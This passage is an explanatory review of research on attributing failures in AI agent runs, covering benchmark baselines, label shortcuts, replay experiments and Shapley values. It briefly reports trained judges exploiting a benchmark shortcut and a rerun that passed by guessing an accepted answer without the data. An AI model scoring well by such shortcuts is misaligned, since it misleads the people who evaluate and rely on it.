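lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule.

On the smaller Llama model's airline runs, a method with 53% accuracy has a lift of −35 percentage points, because always naming the last step gets 88%. Choosing the best of three rules and scoring it on the same runs would slightly overstate its accuracy, so the researchers also chose the rule on a random half of the runs and scored it on the other half. Repeating this over many splits changed none of the conclusions. They count a method as better only if its lift is too large to be chance, after correcting for the number of methods compared.

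A positive lift is good evidence that a method used something other than these fixed positions. A method with a negative lift may still have used the run's content well, because a fixed-position rule can score higher when it suits the labels.

Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When, where the labels aren't concentrated at the end. The best simple rule is to name the first step for teams built by algorithm, which is right 15.9% of the time, and the last step for Magentic-One, which is right 12.1% of the time.

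| Published system | Teams built by algorithm | Lift | Magentic-One | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| AgenTracer, given the right answer | 42.9% | +27.0 | | |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | 37.3% | +21.4 | | |
| AgenTracer, best result | | | 20.7% | +8.6 (unclear) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | 17.2% | +5.1 (unclear) |
| CHIEF | | | 29.3% | +17.2 |
| Best result in the original Who&When paper | 25.4% | +9.5 (unclear) | 8.6% | −3.4 (unclear) |

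Six of the ten results survive. RAFFLES is the only system whose results survive on both sets of runs, and the original paper's best results survive on neither.

The outcome depends on which position-only rules are allowed. If a rule can name any fixed step, the best one for the teams built by algorithm is to always pick the second step, which is right 26% of the time. That is slightly better than the original paper's best result, but the other systems in that column stay well ahead. The newer methods from late 2026 should stay ahead too, although Naagarajan and Streif didn't test them. For example, the scores of Liao and colleagues would be about 34 and 21 points above the simplest rules.

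The methods that the two researchers ran themselves did worse. Six of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark had a reliably positive lift, so some methods still do well after the correction. All six were language models looking for the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The mistakes in these benchmarks are spread out enough that position is almost useless for finding them, and the models easily beat the position rules. On school-level problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the mistake 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best position rule.

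### A benchmark that gave itself away

Labels can also allow shortcuts that don't depend on position. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, the newer benchmark whose builders planted errors in runs. One part contains 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that does household chores in a text-based game. Each run has 30 steps. A rule that picked the last step with any written reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning said, found the planted error in 310 of the runs, or 99.7%.

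The rule works because of how the builders inserted the errors. They added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it go wrong, then let the run continue. In ALFAgent, the steps after that contain actions but no written reasoning, so the reasoning stops exactly at the error. The last action itself was almost never the mistake. A rule that chose between the final step and the one before it was right in only 2 runs.

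GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of these runs. Xu and Gao then trained two small open models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored 99.7% to 100% on runs they hadn't seen, which would place them far above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. To test what the models had learned, the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible sentences about the task and left the error in place. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

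When the trained judges were wrong, they always named a step after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. Because they had learned from labels with a shortcut, they placed blame too late once the shortcut was gone. Few of them moved all the way to the new last step with reasoning, so a test that only counted how often the answer followed the moved cue would have missed the problem, which showed up as a loss of accuracy.

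GPT-4.1's mistakes on the original runs probably don't show a bias towards late steps, even though 87 of its 128 wrong answers (68%) fell after the error. The planted errors come early, with about 21 of the 30 steps after them on average, so picking wrong steps at random would have put about 73% after the error. Claude Sonnet 5's figure was 79%, which isn't far from that either. Testing whether a judge blames late steps too often therefore requires knowing how many late steps it could have picked.

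The planted errors are easy to recognise even without the gap in the reasoning. A simple classifier that counted words, and was given only one step's reasoning at a time, found all 311 errors in ALFAgent. It also found 95% of those in 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, where the reasoning normally continues to the end. Some of these errors may be plain to any careful reader, such as when the agent decides that a CD will do in place of the cellphone it was asked to fetch. But the classifier can't compare a step with the task or with earlier steps, so a judge may also score well here without being able to make those comparisons.

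This affects how to interpret the high scores that newer attribution methods have reached on planted errors, such as the one Jin and colleagues got after training on other tasks from Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao didn't examine that method. It may well understand the runs, but a high score on this benchmark is no longer much evidence that it does.

### When the last step deserves the blame

Sometimes the last action is the cause. When the refund agent did everything else right and then paid the wrong customer, the payment alone ruined the run. Deleting a database or sending a confidential file can also ruin an otherwise good run. Penalising every verdict that picks the last step would therefore be as wrong as always blaming that step. Measuring lift avoids this because it compares accuracy over many runs without adjusting individual verdicts.

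Some of the planted errors also came late. In smolagents, 52% of them were at the final step. Among 168 runs of a system that answers questions about videos, always blaming the final step was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.1. How often blaming the final step is right depends on where the builders planted the errors, so it is weak evidence of where agents go wrong by themselves.

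There can also be a principled reason to place blame later. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures from three agent systems, whose labelling rule considers who was supposed to catch an error. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check it, misses it two steps later, the missed check is labelled as the failure, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the definition in Who&When, the failure would be the invented fact, since it is the earliest mistake whose correction saves the run. Both labels are reasonable, and which one a developer needs depends on whether they want to stop agents inventing facts or maintain the checker.

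TraceElephant's main result is that judges do better with fuller traces, meaning traces with more detail about each step. Who&When mostly records what each agent wrote. TraceElephant also records the input each agent had at the time, including its prompt and the messages it could see, and adds a description of the whole system. The judge could read to the end of the run in every condition that TraceElephant compared, so the result doesn't contradict the case against letting judges see too much. The table gives the results for a judge that could look through the trace with simple tools.

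| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except each step's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only each step's outputs | 54% | 17% |

The rise from 17% to 30% is the 76% relative improvement the paper reports. The improvement makes sense because an agent can't be blamed for ignoring a fact it never received, and only the inputs show what it received. This result doesn't conflict with the experiment on hindsight, because a judge could have all these inputs for the early steps and still not know how the run ended.

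A more relevant comparison in the paper is between two ways of showing the judge a trace. One method showed the whole trace at once, and the other revealed it a step at a time and stopped as soon as the judge blamed a step. The judge found the right step in 28% of failures with the whole trace and 17% with the step-by-step method. This is only weak evidence that seeing later steps helps. The step-by-step method did better on Who&When, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it scored lower here because long inputs overwhelmed the judge. The experts who made the labels had also read each run to the end. If hindsight influenced them, a judge with the same hindsight would agree with them more often, whether or not they were right.

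The benchmark also shows that a judge's accuracy can depend on where the error occurs. For Magentic-One, the judge found the right step in 8% of failures when the labelled step was early, 19% when it was in the middle and 52% when it was late. The judge may favour late steps, or early errors may be harder to see. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for twenty steps, while a web page that contradicts the answer is easy to notice. The difficulty of seeing early errors probably explains a good part of the pattern, because accuracy stayed fairly stable from early to late in the other two systems, where a general habit of blaming late steps should also have shown up.

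The last step can matter for preventing the next failure even when it didn't cause the previous one. In the failed refund, the payment contributed little to the failure, but it was the last point at which anyone could have stopped the refund. If the shop makes its agent ask a person before every payment, that one check could catch a wrong policy, a wrong sum or a wrong customer.

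## Whether replaying a run can find the decision that mattered

Replaying a run lets an investigator test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a judge reading a log can only guess. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well this works. He et al. replayed parts of coding agents' runs 1,901 times and couldn't establish the effect of a single step. Two months later, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reported that the best language models could repair about half of a set of failed runs by changing one action in each.

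### Nearly two thousand replays

He and colleagues used the same kind of file-search task as in their test of full-trace judges. They took 38 tasks, picked five evenly spaced points in each run, and let the agent continue eight times from each of these 190 points. The total of 1,901 replays is higher than 8 × 190, presumably because some points needed extra replays with a substituted action. They scored each replay by the share of the right files that the agent named. A pass-or-fail score would rarely have changed, since the agent passed 94% of the 499 tasks in the full collection.

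When the agent's next action varied between replays, the researchers compared the average score at one point with the average at the point before. When the agent always took the same action, they substituted another plausible one, such as looking at a related file, and let the agent continue from there.

Of the 190 effects, 10 (5.3%) had a p-value below 0.05, meaning a result this extreme would turn up less than one time in twenty if the step made no difference. Chance alone would produce about nine or ten such results in 190 tests. None of the 10 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

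This doesn't show that the steps were unimportant, and He and colleagues don't claim it does. At about half the points, all eight replays got the same score, as we might expect from an agent that nearly always succeeds. At the other points, eight replays gave only a rough estimate.

### How many replays one step needs

Suppose an investigator replays a run n times with the original action and n times with a different one. If both success rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). With eight replays of each action, that is 25 percentage points. If the different action actually raises the success rate by 20 points, the measured difference could still be anywhere from a 20-point drop to a 60-point gain.

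To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (A result needs 1.96 to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 ensures that four experiments in five get that far.) Near 50%, the number of replays in each arm is therefore about

n = 0.5 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 3.9 / d²,

where d is the effect. The table applies this to a run of 20 steps. Neighbouring steps share a point, so measuring every step takes 21 sets of replays. The last column assumes the speed at which He and colleagues worked, about 150 replays an hour.

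| Effect to detect | Replays in each arm | Replays for all 20 steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 16 | 336 | 2 hours |
| 25 points | 63 | 1,323 | 9 hours |
| 10 points | 392 | 8,232 | 55 hours |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 32,928 | 9 days |

An investigator can find a step that ruined a run outright in an afternoon, but finding one that lost ten points takes about 390 replays in each arm. Correcting for having tested 20 steps nearly doubles that number.

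Replay results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. Scores in He and colleagues' experiment had an average variance of 0.034, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss, so a typical standard error was about 0.09. Even with this lower variance, eight replays would reliably reveal only effects of about 26 points or more.

Their correction for multiple tests made detection even harder. A single real effect among the 190 would have needed a p-value below about 0.0005. If the results had been passes and fails, a standard exact test would give 0.0014 for seven successes out of eight against none, and 0.0002 for eight against none. A single decisive step would therefore have been detected only if it turned eight failures into eight successes.

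He and colleagues doubt that more replays would help much, because they think the uncertainty comes mainly from the task. After adjusting for the average score, the task accounted for 64% of the differences between replay points in how widely scores varied, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The position of the step and the type of tool made no detectable difference. But this is weak evidence against decisive steps, because a decisive step that comes early in one run and late in another would leave no overall pattern by position.

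### Repairing failures that repeat

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. One type of task closely resembles the headphone refund. The agent has to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the shop's files contain both an outdated policy and the current one.

A second model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run to the end and names one step and one replacement action. The system restores the shop to its exact state before that step and executes the replacement, and the original agent then continues alone, five times over. The system also runs a placebo replay, which restores the same state but keeps the agent's original action. The score is

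causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

The diagnoser knows how the run ended, so hindsight may influence its choice of step. This matters less here than for a judge who only assigns blame, because a badly chosen repair fails.

When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps and kept the original action as a placebo, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without that placebo, an evaluation would have credited such successes to the repair, even though restarting alone can produce them.

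They also selected failures that tend to repeat. After each of 124 clean failures, the agent tried the task twice more, and the researchers kept the failure only if at least one of those attempts also failed. They then replayed the run five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and dropped it if more than one replay succeeded. This left 62 failures, with an average success rate of 3.5% in those replays. With only five replays, a run with a true 30% chance of recovery would still be kept about half the time. The final scores don't depend on a perfect filter, though, because the placebo uses fresh replays.

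Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 normally and 28.1 when it had to intervene at the last step. Always choosing the last step matched the labels well in some of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, but it is a handicap when the score depends on whether the repair works.

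In one 44-step run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The diagnosers tried four kinds of repair.

| Replacement | Models that chose it | Successes after the replacement | Successes in the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
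| Step 42: refund a larger amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rewriting the email clearly worked, since nine models tried it and nearly every continuation succeeded. The larger refund apparently broke something that had been right. The lookup is harder to judge, because a gap at least as large as three successes to none would occur by chance about one time in six. Five replays are too few to settle most individual cases, and the benchmark gets its precision by averaging over 62 cases. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures twice and got similar averages, 37.1 and 33.5. But it chose a different step 26% of the time, and its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average.

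### How both results can be true

The most obvious difference is that He and colleagues studied ordinary steps of an agent that usually succeeded, while Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent would probably repeat. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of one type of task. In 210 attempts they found three repeated failures, but none was stable enough to use because the agent recovered from each in at least 60% of replays. *ReplayRCA* therefore had no usable failures from an agent about as reliable as the one He and colleagues studied.

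Another difference is that in a failed run, step contributions only divide up the chance of success that the agent had to lose. From the first irreversible action onwards, the agents in *ReplayRCA* had an average success rate of only 3.5%, so all their later steps together could account for a loss of only 3.5 points. Yet a well-chosen replacement, usually at one of those later steps, let the agent succeed about half the time. Step contributions show where an agent's chance of success changed, and an agent that was heading for failure from the start may have no such step. *ReplayRCA* instead measures where outside help would do the most good.

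The diagnosers read the whole run and searched for a good repair, choosing both the step and the replacement. He et al. tested evenly spaced points, and when they substituted an action, they didn't look for the best one. The two findings can both be true, since one correction among dozens of steps can be effective even if a typical step has little effect.

A successful repair doesn't have to be at the original mistake either. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund counts as a successful repair. Diagnosers that chose the final step themselves succeeded 90% of the time, mostly on runs where the agent had left out one action at the end. In the failed headphone refund, replacing the payment with the right amount would always work for this customer, but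 the agent will open the outdated policy again for the next one.

Replaying a run is a good way to test whether a proposed correction works. To find where the run started to go wrong, the investigator has to compare corrections at several steps, with enough replays of each to tell their effects apart.

### Methods that search for the step

Several other systems use replay to label the decisive step automatically, and which step they label depends on their stopping rule. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Who&When, gives a language model the failed run and the correct solution. The model proposes a correction for each action in turn, starting with the first, and the system reruns everything after it. The system labels the first action whose correction is followed by success as the decisive step.

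This procedure doesn't check how often the agent would succeed if it were rerun from the same step without a correction. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of recovering on each rerun, and its real mistake comes after ten harmless steps. The chance that correcting at least one of those ten steps appears to work is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so most labels would land on a step before the real mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it holds a step responsible if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. The refund agent succeeds 20% of the time when it simply restarts from just after opening the outdated policy, so five changes to the order lookup that have no effect would still produce at least one success 67% of the time.

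*AgenTracer* also creates failures by inserting an error into a successful run. If the run then fails, the inserted error becomes the label. But a rerun may fail for some other reason. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 54 successful runs three times each without inserting an error, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. It redraws the agent's decision at each step, lets the run continue many times, and picks the latest step at which redrawing still rescues the run at a rate above zero, allowing for sampling error. Shah adopted this rule because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even a harmless early step seems to matter.

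In the headphone refund, replays from just before each of the four steps would succeed 60%, 20%, 20% and 5% of the time. With 20 replays per step, an investigator using the rule would probably pick the computation, since one success in 20 is hard to distinguish from none. With 1,000 replays per step, the 5% success rate would be clear, and the investigator would pick the payment. Both answers miss the policy step, where most of the chance of success was lost. The rule finds the last opportunity to save the run, and the step it identifies moves later as the investigator collects more data.

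Luan and colleagues tested whether popular repair methods correct failures or just give the system another chance to succeed by luck. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task up to three times, with no guidance, repaired 6.9% of them. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer before retrying repaired 4.3%, and adding a separate critic repaired 3.7%, so the feedback gave no advantage over simply rerunning the task.

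Their own method detects suspicious steps, such as a repeated action that makes no progress. It rebuilds the run up to that step and gives the system an instruction suited to the symptom. One such intervention repaired 20% of the failures, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. But only the interventions at suspicious steps used evidence about the symptom, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from giving better instructions.

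A rerun can also pass without repairing the fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the system couldn't extract the weather records. In an unguided rerun, the system still couldn't extract them, but it gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns.

### When two errors interact

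Changing one decision at a time works badly when a run contains several errors. Suppose the refund agent computes the wrong amount and pays the wrong customer. Either error alone would make the run fail, so the run still fails when only one is corrected, and both errors appear harmless.

Suppose the agent opens the outdated policy and later ignores a warning from the payment system that the amount looks wrong. The run fails only because the agent made both mistakes, so correcting either one would save it. Each mistake therefore appears to deserve all the blame, and the blame assigned to the two adds up to twice the damage.

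Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the blame so that it adds up correctly. Start from a run with all the errors corrected and put the errors back one at a time, in random order. An error's share is the average increase in the chance of failure when it goes back in:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of errors already back in the run, and v(S) is the chance of failure with exactly those errors present. When either error is enough, the first one to go back in causes the failure and the second adds nothing. When both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second causes the failure. Each error comes first in half the orders, so each gets a half in both cases.

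| | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the first error only | Fail | Pass |
| Correct the second error only | Fail | Pass |
| Correct both | Pass | Pass |
| Blame from changing one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The totals are now right, but the two cases look the same even though they need different repairs. The shop has to fix both errors in the wrong-amount case, but fixing either one is enough in the ignored-warning case. To know what to repair, a developer needs the individual pass and fail results as well as the Shapley values.

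Shah tested a sampled version of the calculation on an artificial example where a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. A redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so the two original errors together raise the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1. Each error should get half of that increase, about 0.455, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The method therefore works on an example with a known answer, but Shah hasn't validated it on real agents.

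An exact calculation needs v(S) for every combination of kept and changed steps. A run of T steps has 2^T combinations, or about a million for 20 steps. Replaying each one eight times, at the speed of He and colleagues' experiment, would take more than six years. Shah's sampled version draws random orders instead of trying them all, but 100 orders for a 20-step run would still take 16,800 replays at eight per combination, or nearly five days. Picking a few suspicious steps first takes far fewer replays, because five steps have only 32 combinations.

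Some replays also combine steps that would hardly ever occur together. For example, a replay might correct the policy but keep the refund computation based on the old rules, even though an agent that had read the current policy would have no reason to use the old ones.

Interacting errors probably explain some of the five failures in *ReplayRCA* that no model could repair. Diagnosers could replace only one action. In the 13 runs where the automatic check found at least three kinds of fault, their average causal repair was 13.4 points. In runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, the average was 73.5 points, perhaps because an agent that overlooks an order tends to leave it out of both the refunds and the email.

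### Where a run can't be replayed

Even in software, it is easy to restore a run incorrectly without noticing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, by saving the state at 24 points, restoring it, and comparing what followed with the original run. The saved states matched exactly, yet the continuation differed at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, so the restored runs met different tool failures.

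Five restored copies always matched each other because they all started from the same wrong random-number position. Comparing them would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final score, which never changed. Once the researchers also saved the random-number position, every restored run matched the original.

An investigator who only wants average success rates doesn't need replays to match the original run exactly, as long as they have the same mix of chance events. Exact matches can be hard to get, because models that run on a provider's servers may respond differently to the same call. In a small check by the same researchers, a hosted model reproduced none of four repeated calls, while a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34. Providers also update or withdraw models, and then nobody can replay the original agent.

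Outside services change as well. SymTrace, a replay system by Luan and colleagues, records every response from a model or tool and feeds these back until it reaches the step under study. From that step on, the agent needs live responses. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. Overall, SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns. The advantage grew to 26 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse at least nine recorded steps.

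Live users are harder to reset than software because a customer can't forget the first conversation. The shop could use a simulated customer, but the results would show how the agent does with the simulator, and the simulator in the airline tests sometimes ended conversations too early. The shop could instead run an experiment on new requests, such as randomly choosing whether the agent asks the customer to confirm the amount. That would measure the average effect of asking, which may be enough to decide on a new rule, but it can't show what went wrong in the headphones case.

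Irreversible actions can't be safely replayed in the real system, because replaying a refund, for example, would pay the customer twice. Shah uses mock tools and does not cover real ones with side effects. A developer can also have a second model check such actions before the agent carries them out. Canale and Soulis tested this in their simulated shop, where a supervisor could replace one pending action per run without knowing how the run would end. Five supervisors raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 points, and they intervened needlessly in one to eight of 25 runs that were going to succeed. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest supervisor, although it was among the better models at repairing the same failures afterwards. It often stepped in early to make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

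Replay is also impossible when the log is incomplete, as when an agent's software replaces a long history with a summary. He and colleagues point out that the software decides when to do this, so a developer could have it summarise only in randomly chosen runs and measure the effect, though they didn't run that experiment.

When testing single steps is impractical or impossible, changing more of the run at once can still be informative. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct copy of the project, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. The comparison shows that earlier mistakes caused many of the later failures, but it doesn't identify which edits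 were responsible.
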